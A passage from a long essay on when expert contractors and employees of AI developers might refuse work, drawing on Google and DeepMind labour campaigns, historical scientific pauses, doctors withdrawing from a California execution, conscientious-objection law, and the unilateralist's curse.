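Winning the ballot would not give anyone a right to refuse. Google's lawyers argue that employees can bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts and technologies they work on. British law gives them some support, because it obliges an employer to bargain with a union recognised in this way only over pay, hours and holidays. Bargaining over anything else needs the employer's agreement. The union could still threaten to strike. A strike over which tasks an employee must perform would probably be easier to defend in court than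 one over Google's customers, so the right to refuse may be more achievable than an end to the military contracts.

A former DeepMind engineer has filed a legal claim against Google. According to BHRRC's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*, he handed out flyers in the London offices against Google's work for Israel and urged colleagues to join a union. After meetings with him, Google concluded that he had resigned. He denies this and claims Google discriminated against him for his belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. Google disputes his account. If a tribunal agreed with him, other employees with similar convictions might gain some protection without a union agreement, but the claim concerns how Google treated a protester, not whether he could decline a task.

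The organisers think they have unusual leverage. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, the company worries about losing them, and it has not laid anyone off in years. Liguori argues that developers could not withstand a strike because their models need constant maintenance, though she does not think a strike is close. These views are more optimistic than what Google's employees said in the spring, perhaps because DeepMind's researchers are scarcer than Google's other staff. The leverage may not last, and organisers told Steinhorn they wanted a union now, before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable as well.

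### Why some campaigns succeeded

The campaigns differ most in what the employer could do instead of agreeing.

| Campaign | Main demand | What the workers could withhold | What the employer could do instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalLogic raters, 2025 | Fairer pay and job security | Ratings of AI answers | Hire others or automate | Dismissals |
| Project Maven, 2018 | End one contract | Skilled work on one product | Keep a small contract and lose staff | Google did not renew |
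| Pentagon letter, 2026 | Reject classified military work | Work on a general-purpose model | Sign, as competitors had | Google signed |
| Liguori's campaign, 2026 | Stop enforcing one clause | Nothing, as she had resigned | Sue a former employee in public | Google gave way |
| DeepMind union, 2026 | Ethics body, right to refuse, end to military work | Research on Gemini | Contest what the union may bargain over | Ballot expected |

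Scarce skills help workers, but they have not been enough. The researchers who opposed the Pentagon agreement were far harder to replace than GlobalLogic's raters, but Google overruled them because refusing the Pentagon looked riskier than upsetting them. Scarce skills were not always necessary either, since Appen's raters got a pay rise without them, and Liguori had already left.

Both campaigns made a narrow demand that the company could easily meet and would have been embarrassed to refuse. Outsiders could also check whether the company had complied. They can see whether Google renewed a contract or sued a critic, but not whether it kept a promise to use AI responsibly. The DataWorks annotators' demand was also narrow, but much harder to check.

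Legal status mattered mainly after a campaign had failed. DeepMind's staff can take their case to a government committee, and if they win a ballot, Google must respect the result. GlobalLogic's raters had legal rights but no functioning labour board to enforce them, and a self-employed biologist on Mercor's platform lacks even those rights. The biologist also has fewer ways to attract attention. Reporters had covered Google for two decades before Maven, but few readers have heard of the vendors, and a contractor often does not know which developer to name.

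These few well-known disputes cannot show how often organizing works, because small campaigns that ended quietly would not appear among them. They do suggest that a demand to leave out a hazardous capability would be among the hardest to win. A developer that stopped training its models on advanced biology might lose scientific customers to competitors that continued, and outsiders could not easily verify that it had stopped.

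Expert contractors would have a better chance with a demand like Liguori's. In their 2024 open letter, AI employees sought a promise not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and contractors could ask both vendors and developers for the same promise. It would require very little of the companies, refusing it would look bad, and any contractor could read it. Kenya's annotators are already asking for looser non-disclosure agreements, so the two groups could make the demand together.

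## What happened when scientists and doctors withheld their work

Scientists and doctors have withheld their skills several times since 1939 because they thought the work was dangerous or wrong. Some refusals failed within weeks, but one stopped a California execution that still has not taken place 20 years later. Most of the people involved had far more standing than a data vendor's contractor, so contractors would probably have less success.

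### Fission research, 1939 and 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions for more than five years when other scientists discovered in late 1938 that uranium atoms could split. Szilard feared that a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others, would make enormously powerful bombs possible. He tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the attempt from private papers and interviews.

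The plan required a fairly small sacrifice. Physicists would still submit their papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the results privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, at first replied "Nuts!" but agreed in March 1939 to delay the Columbia group's papers. A laboratory in Washington and several leading British physicists also promised to help.

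Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had just published the finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons, the particles that could keep a chain reaction going. When Szilard's friends cabled to ask the team to delay publishing more results, Joliot refused. He believed in open science, expected others to publish if he didn't, and needed discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. Because of a mistaken press report, his team also believed that Americans had already announced the important result. The French doubted that the plan to withhold results had much support, since as far as they knew it came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or another famous physicist had written to them.

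The Columbia group gave up after about three weeks and published. Joliot's next paper, in April, led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union. A single laboratory was enough to end the scheme, because the others saw little point in keeping secret what Joliot's group in Paris was publishing.

A second attempt succeeded in 1940. The US government had set up a uranium committee but left any censorship to the scientists. In June, as German troops overran France, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the physicists' committee controlled all American publication on fission. Breit did not have to persuade every laboratory, because physicists who wanted to publish needed a journal. He also expected to publish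 the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists who held back papers, since they had not yet made their names and would lose the most.

Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for use in a reactor. German physicists got the same measurement wrong and turned to a much scarcer material. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The physicists' voluntary system of withholding results lasted until the U.S. government took over the research and made it secret.

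But the absence of published research was also a clue that secret work was under way. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography of the physicist Georgy Flerov, says that in 1942 he noticed that nuclear research had disappeared from foreign journals, concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one. His letter probably mattered less than espionage. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, attributes the Kremlin's growing interest to secret reports about the British and American programmes, which arrived shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. A sudden refusal by AI contractors could also alert others, since anyone who learned which project they had left would know where to look for something dangerous.

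### Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, helped build the atomic bomb at Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build one first. In March 1944 he was shocked when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. By late 1944 it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their own project, and Rotblat asked to leave. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once the German threat had gone.

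Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason, but stayed. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that the most common explanation was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed the project should have stopped, but feared that leaving would damage their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

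Rotblat had no chance to change their minds. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file and accused him of planning to give the Soviets the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily disproved the accusation, but still had to promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, and the project tested its first bomb less than seven months later.

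Rotblat's refusal protected his conscience but had no visible effect on the bomb. He had more influence later, when he helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. He and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. A contractor who leaves a project under a confidentiality agreement is in much the same position as Rotblat was in 1944, though without the threat of a spying charge. Colleagues may notice that the contractor has left, but they do not learn why.

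### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and cause cancer. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned Paul Berg of Stanford to object to one such experiment, and Berg postponed it after consulting other scientists.

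Another early case shows how hard it was for a junior scientist to act alone. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), was reluctant to share samples of hybrid viruses unless recipients acknowledged the possible hazards and agreed to take precautions. James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, told Lewis he had several ways to force him to hand over the samples. Lewis supplied them the next month but kept pressing his superiors for a policy, and NIH eventually adopted such precautions for later samples.

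By 1973 researchers had combined genes from two sources in bacteria, and people at a scientific conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers. The Academy turned to Berg, who assembled a small group. In July 1974 the group published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment until someone had assessed the risks. The 11 signatories admitted that the risks were unproven and that the pause might prevent some worthwhile work.

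Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the pause. It lasted about seven months, until some 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume work under strict precautions. In July 1976, NIH issued detailed guidelines that matched the precautions to the risk, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and protective clothing, and required weakened bacteria for some experiments.

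Several things made the pause easy to comply with. The letter covered only certain experiments and promised a meeting early the next year, so complying meant delaying some work by months. Its signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique and had a lot to lose by waiting. Scientists also get credit for a discovery by publishing it, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to hide the results or admit to having broken it. And NIH, which funded most of the research, could stop funding laboratories that ignored its guidelines.

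Fear of outside regulation helped too. Alexander Capron, a lawyer at the meeting, told Michigan Public (2025) that the legal experts had warned the scientists to be careful or less sympathetic people would step in. Members of Congress, states and towns still proposed laws on the research, and opponents sued to stop it. Congress passed none of the bills, but some places, such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted their own rules. The arguments went on for about five years. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg said in 1977 that the pause had been right at the time but that he didn't know whether he would do it again.

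Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, so nobody had to decide what to do if the research turned out to be both extremely valuable and extremely dangerous. This makes the pause a weaker precedent for hazardous capabilities. The scientists were also only postponing work they wanted to do.

Critics think the success story leaves out too much. Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025) describes what happened behind the scenes at Asilomar. According to South Seattle Emerald's summary of that research, *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had applied for a patent on the main technique before the meeting. One of the organisers knew but kept quiet, because the news could have made the meeting look like a way to restart profitable work. The patent eventually earned the universities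 and inventors about $255 million.

The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, arguing that a 1972 treaty already banned them. The historian Charles Weiner, whom GMWatch (2025) quotes, observed that the meeting concentrated "on the means, not the ends". Three respected Soviet scientists attended without revealing their links to their government's secret weapons programme, which planned to use the new methods. The pause and the guidelines dealt with accidents in laboratories whose staff wanted to be careful, and offered no protection against a government breaking the treaty.

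### Two pauses in bird flu research

The next major pause in biology came after scientists had already done the experiments that caused alarm. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave important details out of the papers. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days to allow public discussion.

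The researchers extended the pause to about a year, and none of them is known to have broken it. The field was small, and the signatories included the heads of the two laboratories at the centre of the dispute. But the results people were most worried about already existed. The advisory board withdrew its objection to revised versions of the papers, and the journals had published both by June 2012. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013. They said it had served its purpose in many countries, but that anyone who depended on US funding should wait for new US rules.

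The second pause came from the US government. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous in mammals. It also asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. NIH initially halted 18 projects but soon let several continue, partly because they were useful for developing treatments and vaccines. The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals.

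The government's pause lasted about three times as long as the researchers' own, and it applied even to people who disagreed with it. The researchers could end their own pause whenever they decided the public had had enough time to discuss the work, but federally funded projects could not resume without the money. Laboratories with other funding could continue. Some of the researchers whose grants NIH had stopped objected that the rules were too broad and held up routine public health work. A worker's refusal can similarly hold up safeguard work that only looks alarming.

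### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in *Science* that nobody try to make a mirror bacterium unless new evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the work. Nobody had yet made one. The proteins and DNA in every known organism are built from molecules with a particular handedness, and a mirror bacterium would be built from their mirror images. The scientists warned that the immune systems of people and animals might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that it might spread widely because it would have few natural enemies. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

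They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so most of them gave up only a distant possibility, which made it relatively easy to agree. Scientists who met at Asilomar in February 2025, for the 50th anniversary of the original conference, broadly supported a red line around mirror life, according to Biosafety Now's *Spineless Again*. The campaign group, which wanted tougher limits on dangerous virus research, called mirror life "an easy target". Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), an account by one participant, says the meeting's subjects were too varied for a discussion like the one that had settled matters in 1975.

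Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and an ethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. Disagreement over earlier steps is harder to resolve, because mirror-image molecules could make long-lasting medicines, but some of the tools for producing them would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes such molecules, has argued that fears about a remote possibility should not stop the wider research. Nobody is known to have made a mirror bacterium by the end of 2026, but it is too early to credit the warning, because nobody was close to making one in 2024 either.

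AI developers face a similar question about where to stop. A biologist could easily refuse to help a model plan an attack, and few respectable developers would ask for that. Refusing to write dual-use exercises that might make the model capable of planning one would mean giving up useful work that many colleagues consider harmless.

### The doctors who withdrew from an execution

California planned to execute Michael Morales by lethal injection just after midnight on February 21, 2006. He would receive a sedative, then a drug to paralyse him, then one to stop his heart. His lawyers argued that he might be conscious when he received the second and third drugs, and that records suggested this had happened to at least six other prisoners. Judge Jeremy Fogel told California to either change the drugs or have a medical expert check that Morales was unconscious.

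The state chose the expert, and first proposed the prison warden, who had no medical training. According to Human Rights Watch, a spokesman for the attorney general said that the warden was qualified to "a lay-person standard". The judge rejected the proposal, and California found two anaesthesiologists. Shortly before the execution, an appeals court's opinion suggested that they might have to intervene personally if Morales woke up or seemed to be in pain. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty Years Since the Last Scheduled Execution in California* reports that they withdrew hours before the execution was due to begin, saying that what the state now asked of them was "ethically unacceptable".

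California then tried another method the court would allow, in which a licensed professional would inject a fatal dose of the sedative alone. According to Associated Press' *California delays execution*, the state could not find a doctor, nurse or other suitably licensed person willing to do this before the death warrant expired that night. It called off the execution, and in December the judge ruled that its procedure risked violating the constitution. California has not scheduled an execution since, and Governor Gavin Newsom formally suspended executions in 2019.

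The two doctors stopped one execution, but courts and politicians extended the halt to 20 years. The doctors' refusal was effective because a judge had insisted on medical expertise and rejected the obvious substitute, and because the deadline left the state no time to look for replacements. National and state medical associations opposed doctors taking part in executions, but the profession was divided. Truthout's *Practicing Medicine on Death Row* cites a 2001 survey in which 41% of physicians said they would assist with a lethal injection or carry one out. *The Role of State Medical Boards In Regulating Physician Participation In Executions* (2009) reports that in most of the states whose laws seem to expect doctors to take part, medical boards have limited power to discipline those who do.

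### How states replaced unwilling doctors and drug companies

Other states found people who were less scrupulous and sometimes less qualified. Lain (2026) reports in *Lethal Injection Then and Now* that Missouri used a doctor who had faced more than 20 malpractice suits and admitted to sometimes transposing numbers. Arizona used a nurse with a suspended licence. In Tennessee in May 2026, staff punctured the prisoner Tony Carruthers at least a dozen times without managing to insert the necessary lines, and a doctor tried a more dangerous procedure that he had not performed in over a decade. Officials gave up after more than an hour.

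These failures support the sceptics' warning that a refusal can leave less careful people doing the work. But the resulting scandals gave opponents of the death penalty new evidence and new grounds to sue. Lain argues that this slowed executions and reduced public trust in the states that carried them out. An unsuitable replacement on an AI project would be less likely to have this effect, because few people outside the project would see the result.

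Drug companies' refusals hindered the states' executions more than individual doctors' refusals did. In 2010 Italy would not license a plant to make an important execution drug without a guarantee that none of it would be used in executions, and Britain stopped exporting the drug to the United States for the same reason. The European Union introduced wider export controls the next year. In 2016 Pfizer became the last major manufacturer to restrict sales of its drugs, which left the states with no legal way to get the large companies' products for executions.

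States responded by buying from obscure suppliers and hiding what the drugs were for. Arizona used a distributor that operated from the back of a London driving school. An Ohio official told colleagues who were phoning possible sellers to "make sure you say we are the Department of Mental Health". The companies had a clear policy, lawyers, and contracts that restricted resale, but buyers still deceived them. A biologist who refuses any project intended to make models more dangerous, but has to rely on a vendor's description of the work, is much easier to deceive.

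Secrecy laws then made it safer for others to replace those who refused. The Death Penalty Information Center's *States Continue to Push for Execution Secrecy Amid Legal Challenges* (2026) says that every state that actively uses the death penalty now conceals important information about it, such as where the drugs come from or who is on the execution team. South Carolina's 2023 law threatens people who reveal identifying information with up to three years in prison. The law allowed the state to buy drugs and carry out its first executions in more than a decade. The state's American Civil Liberties Union branch argues that it has also frightened potential whistleblowers and conscientious objectors into silence.

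Some states have changed their execution method so that they need fewer medical skills. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Methods of Execution* lists five states that authorise nitrogen gas, which Alabama first used in 2024. In July 2026 Idaho made the firing squad its main method and planned to recruit six police officers, whose names only two officials would know. The head of the state's police association said this was "very far from" the duties officers sign up for, so officers may refuse to take part.

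Refusals by doctors and drug companies had made executions slower, more expensive and more embarrassing, but a determined state could still carry them out. American states executed 47 people in 2025, according to Davis Vanguard's *Surge in Death Penalty Cases Results in 47 Executions Across 11 States* (2026). That was nearly twice as many as the year before, and Florida alone carried out 19, according to Wise's *Executions nearly doubled in the U.S. last year, and soared abroad* (2026). States carried out 16 executions in the first half of 2026, down from 25 in the same period of 2025, according to Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

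### What made a refusal hold

The table compares the cases on four conditions that affected how long people held back and whether it mattered.

| Case | Size of the group | Shared norms | Control of funding | Rivals outside the group | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's plan, 1939 | A few laboratories | Most physicists disliked secrecy | None | Joliot's team | About three weeks |
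| Breit's committee, 1940 | American fission researchers | War made secrecy acceptable | None, but journals controlled publication | German and Soviet scientists | Until the government took over |
| Rotblat, 1944 | One | Few colleagues would act on similar doubts | None | Everyone who stayed | No effect on the project |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A field whose leaders fitted into one meeting | Strong, despite protests | NIH paid for most of the work | Soviet weapons programme | Seven months, then guidelines |
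| Flu researchers, 2012 | 39 signatories | Agreed to a temporary pause | Mostly public funders | Laboratories that had not signed | About a year |
| US flu funding, 2014 | 18 projects at first | Researchers disagreed | US government | Laboratories with other money | Just over three years |
| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 signatories | Strong on mirror bacteria, weaker on earlier steps | Signatories asked funders to refuse | Laboratories making related molecules | Not yet tested |
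| Morales's doctors, 2006 | Two | Medical associations opposed taking part | None, but a court required medical expertise | Staff in other states | 20 years in California |

A small group was neither necessary nor sufficient for a refusal to work. Two doctors' refusal had a lasting effect and one physicist's had none, mainly because a court limited whom California could use to replace the doctors. The strongest refusals had the support of an institution that could block a substitute by withholding money, refusing to print a paper or forbidding an execution.

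### How contractors for AI developers differ

The recombinant DNA researchers already met at conferences and read the same journals, but most of a large vendor's contractors have never met. Only a few people may be able to do a particular specialist job, as with the seven academics who supplied OpenAI's unpublished biology results, but they would have to find each other before they could act together. Confidentiality terms discourage contractors from telling even colleagues which client they are working for, so a famous virologist who wanted to start a pause could not easily find out whom to ask.

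Biologists have professional norms about safety, which expert contractors may share. These norms mostly concern what happens in a laboratory and offer little guidance on whether it is acceptable to teach a model to troubleshoot an experiment. No professional association of biologists is known to oppose such work in the way that medical associations oppose doctors' participation in executions. Contractors also work anonymously. A scientist who broke the 1974 pause would have needed to publish to gain anything from it, but a contractor who broke a similar pause would be paid without anyone else having to know.

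The scientists who paused their work usually kept their salaries, whereas contractors who refuse work lose their pay. Contractors also have no equivalent of NIH to support them, because the developer funds and chooses the work and wants it done. Public funders and universities may have some indirect influence, since many expert contractors seem to have another job. A university that requires biologists to declare outside work could ask them not to train models in certain subjects, just as funders could refuse to support work on mirror bacteria. This would not affect specialists who have left academia, and a badly drafted rule would also keep biologists from working on safeguards.

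Contractors also face more rivals than any of these groups did. A vendor can hire other specialists, and a developer can use its own staff, public text or another model. Rival developers and foreign laboratories are unlikely to join a pause that starts among one vendor's contractors, and they may not even be told about it, whereas Joliot's team received a telegram explaining the plan. Like the flu researchers, contractors often act after the most important work is finished, because a developer that already has their exercises can keep training on them.

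The Morales case suggests that contractors might do better if a developer had promised not to release a model until outside biologists had tested it. If the biologists withdrew, the developer would have to find qualified replacements or delay the release. It would also be under pressure to accept a quick substitute, since outside testers such as SecureBio may have only a few days to report. Unless someone outside the company had the authority to decide who was qualified, as Judge Fogel did, the developer could make the same kind of offer California made with its warden.

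## On what terms refusal could be allowed, and who would answer for it

The law already excuses some people, mainly medical staff and conscripts, from work that their conscience forbids, on conditions that keep the hospital or the army running without them. *Conscience at the End of Life* separates conscientious refusal from civil disobedience, which aims to change a law or policy. A conscientious refuser wants to avoid doing wrong personally and need not want to stop anyone else. A contractor who also hopes to slow a developer down has a second aim, which the existing rules were not made for.

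### Conscience in medicine

The philosopher Julian Savulescu has made the best-known case against letting doctors refuse to provide care. In *Conscientious objection in medicine* (2006), he argued that the law, the fair use of limited resources and the patient's informed wishes should determine what care a patient gets, and that people unwilling to provide it "should not be doctors". In *Doctors Have no Right to Refuse Medical Assistance in Dying* (2016), Savulescu and Schuklenk add that doctors have a monopoly on many services, so patients they turn away may have nowhere else to go. The two propose screening out objectors before training, writing the duties into contracts, and letting other trained people provide services that doctors won't. Sweden gives employees no legal right to object, and Savulescu and Schuklenk report no sign that this has put people off medicine.

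Much of this argument against refusal depends on there being a patient who is entitled to care. A biologist who declines to write training exercises lets down only the developer, since nobody else was entitled to the exercises. The argument is stronger against refusing safeguard work or a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the public benefits from both and can't arrange them itself.

*Conscientious objection to intentional killing* sets out another argument, that employees chose their jobs and can protect their integrity by resigning. On this view, an employer need not accommodate them whenever doing so would seriously burden other people. The argument is less persuasive for contractors who accepted a code-named project without knowing what it was for.

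The bioethicist Mark Wicclair defends a compromise that Snyder Belousek (2026), in *Do not harm*, describes as probably the majority position. Under it, professionals may refuse if they do not harm patients or burden them unduly, tell them about their options, and refer them elsewhere. *Conscientious objection to referrals for abortion* reports that Wicclair also thinks a refusal is easier to justify the more the objector does to reduce the burden on others. One way to reduce it is to give notice in advance, as a contractor could by listing unacceptable subjects when joining a vendor. A contractor could also hand over unfinished work instead of leaving without a word in the middle of a safety test.

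Wicclair separates refusals based on a person's core moral beliefs from those based on the standards of a profession. The distinction is useful here because other people can check the second kind. If a biologist says a task breaks an accepted rule of biosafety, another biologist can judge whether it does, but nobody can check in the same way whether the task violates the first biologist's conscience.

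The duty to refer transfers less well. It exists because a patient still needs care, and even in medicine it has critics. *Conscientious objection to abortion in the developing world* repeats their complaint that "referring to do wrong is still wrong". A contractor who thinks a project could help someone cause mass harm has even less reason to find another biologist for it. It seems enough to require objectors to tell the project lead promptly that they are stopping, and let the vendor find a replacement.

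### How direct a contribution must be

Under Britain's Abortion Act 1967, nobody has a duty to "participate" in an abortion to which they conscientiously object. Two Catholic midwives in Glasgow tested in court what this covered. They coordinated a labour ward that handled about 6,000 births and just under 60 abortions a year. Their employer expected them to assign, supervise and support the midwives who cared for the abortion patients, but not to provide one-to-one care themselves. A Scottish appeal court excused them from any involvement. The UK Supreme Court reversed this in *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan and another* (2014), holding that to participate means to take part in a "hands-on" capacity.

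The judges went through the coordinators' duties one by one. The table pairs some of their answers with the nearest equivalents in data work. These equivalents are only analogies, since no court is known to have ruled on data work.

| Duty on the ward | Could a midwife refuse it? | Nearest equivalent on an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Booking the patient in | No | Recruiting biologists |
| Assigning a midwife | No | Allocating tasks to contractors |
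| Arranging cover for a midwife's break | No | Finding a substitute grader |
| Providing that cover oneself | Yes | Grading in someone's place |
| Passing on another midwife's judgment | No | Forwarding scores to the client |
| Forming the judgment oneself | Yes | Deciding the scores |

On this test, expert contractors have a strong claim to exemption, because writing an exercise or grading an answer is hands-on work. The vendor's recruiters and project leads would have no exemption. But the Abortion Act concerns one procedure, which the judges could say begins with the first drug and ends with delivery. A model's acquisition of a hazardous capability has no such clear start and end. A biologist who writes one dual-use exercise among thousands may be taking part in the training of a useful research assistant. A workable clause would have to name the work it covers, such as writing, demonstrating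 or grading answers in listed subjects when the developer will train on them.

Savulescu and Schuklenk deny that directness matters morally. They imagine a firing squad of ten whose bullets all hit the heart at the same instant. They say each member bears full responsibility and should put down the rifle if the prisoner is innocent, even though the other nine will fire. This is harsher than Glover's view, which gives each bandit a hundredth of the blame. If Savulescu and Schuklenk are right, the hands-on test is only a convenient boundary for employers and courts, and a project lead may have as much reason to object as a grader.

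The ruling also shows that an employer can avoid the issue by not hiring objectors. The judges noted that the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, a charity that provides abortions, refuses to employ anyone with a conscientious objection to them. A data vendor could exclude objectors more quietly by not inviting them to the next project.

### Conscripts and objections to one war

Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and let men apply to local tribunals for exemption on grounds of conscience. According to Bristol Radical History Group's *The ‘Conscience Clause’*, an exemption could be absolute, partial (the man joined a non-combatant or medical corps) or conditional on approved civilian work. Absolute exemption was hard to get. In Hansard (1918), the record of Parliament, a minister said that the Central Tribunal had received 284 appeals from conscientious objectors and granted none of them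 absolute exemption, though he did not know how many had asked for it.

Conditional exemption required the state to find work for the objectors. By October 1916 the tribunals had referred 1,740 men to a committee on "work of national importance" and later withdrawn 180 of the cases. The committee had found suitable work for 71% of the rest, according to Hansard (1916), which left about 450 men without any. *Conscription and Conscientious Objection* (2014) describes how Felix White, a composer who had had a piece played at the Proms, spent two years as a farm labourer. Men given such work were poorly paid and often had to live away from their families. A tribunal refused to exempt Albert James, a shop manager, and he went to prison, fell ill there and died in May 1917.

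Alternative work that is hard and badly paid discourages people from faking a conscientious objection. Moving a contractor to another project at the same rate would not, but a vendor has less need to test sincerity than an army does, because lying may save a conscript's life but only gets a contractor different biology questions. The vendor's main difficulty, like the committee's, is that it can promise other work only if it has some.

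The United States excused conscientious objectors from the draft only if they opposed "participation in war in any form". In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against two men who objected to the Vietnam War in particular, although nobody disputed that they were sincere. Gillette would have fought in national defence or for the United Nations, and Negre, a devout Catholic, believed he had to distinguish just wars from unjust ones.

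The Court reasoned that an objection to one war could rest on almost any fact about it, and that events could quickly make the objection out of date. Officials would struggle to separate conscience from ordinary political disagreement. A man who was "more articulate, better educated, or better counseled" might succeed where another with the same complaint failed. The Court feared that such decisions would look arbitrary to the people who had to fight.

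Almost every contractor would fail this test. A biologist who opposed all AI training would not have signed up, so any objection will be to a particular project and will depend on facts such as who can use the model and how well its safeguards work. The Court's worry about changing facts applies fully, since a biologist might reasonably object in March and withdraw the objection in May, once the developer had fixed a filter. The worry about favoring articulate people applies too, because a virologist with a PhD will write a better objection than an annotator working in a second language.

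But the Court was interpreting a law that forced people to serve, so excusing one man meant sending another. A vendor forces nobody to work and can usually find a willing replacement. It can therefore excuse people even when their reasons are selective, changeable or badly expressed, as long as the excuse covers only the person who asks. If an objection can stop the whole project, though, someone has to judge whether it is correct.

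### When one person can stop a project

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why it is risky to let any one member of a group act for everyone. Suppose several well-meaning people can each take some step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Nobody knows the step's true value, so each person estimates it, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the step is harmful, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic person, who is probably the most mistaken.

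If each person has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking a harmful step is good, the chance that at least one of *N* people takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In one of the paper's examples, the harm is as large as the typical error, which makes *p* about 16%. Even if nobody is selfish or biased, the chance that at least one of them causes the harm is then 50% with four people and 97% with 20.

The same happens in reverse when any one person can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and illustrate it with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused to weep, so Baldr stayed in the underworld.

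Suppose 20 contractors work on a sound project, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it too dangerous. If any one of them can veto it, the chance that it is blocked is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Requiring at least three of them to object cuts that to about 8%, but it also lets more hazardous projects through. The last two columns of the table show how many, first if each worker has a 10% chance of recognising a hazardous project and then if each has a 30% chance, perhaps because the developer has told them what it is for.

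| Objections needed to stop the project | Sound projects blocked | Hazardous projects missed (10% recognition) | Hazardous projects missed (30% recognition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 26% | 39% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 68% | 4% |
| 11 (a majority) | Almost none | Almost all | 98% |

Requiring three objections works well if workers are well informed about the project, but lets through two-thirds of the hazardous projects if they aren't. A majority vote does very well in the paper's own model but would be useless here, even with the better-informed workers, because most of them would still miss the hazard.

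Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people share what they know before deciding, though confidentiality terms make that hard for contractors. Another remedy is for each person to consider what being the only objector would imply. With 20 of the better-informed workers described above, exactly one objection is about 55 times as likely on a sound project as on a hazardous one. A lone objector should take that seriously, unless the other 19 saw different parts of the work or lacked the expertise to spot the problem.

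Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues in reply that such unilateral action is mostly beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better, and that unilateral action may have helped in the past because most people were too deferential. Data workers, who have a lot to lose by objecting, are probably too deferential now. They would veto too much only if objecting became safe and one objection was enough to stop the work.

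### Ways to abuse a refusal

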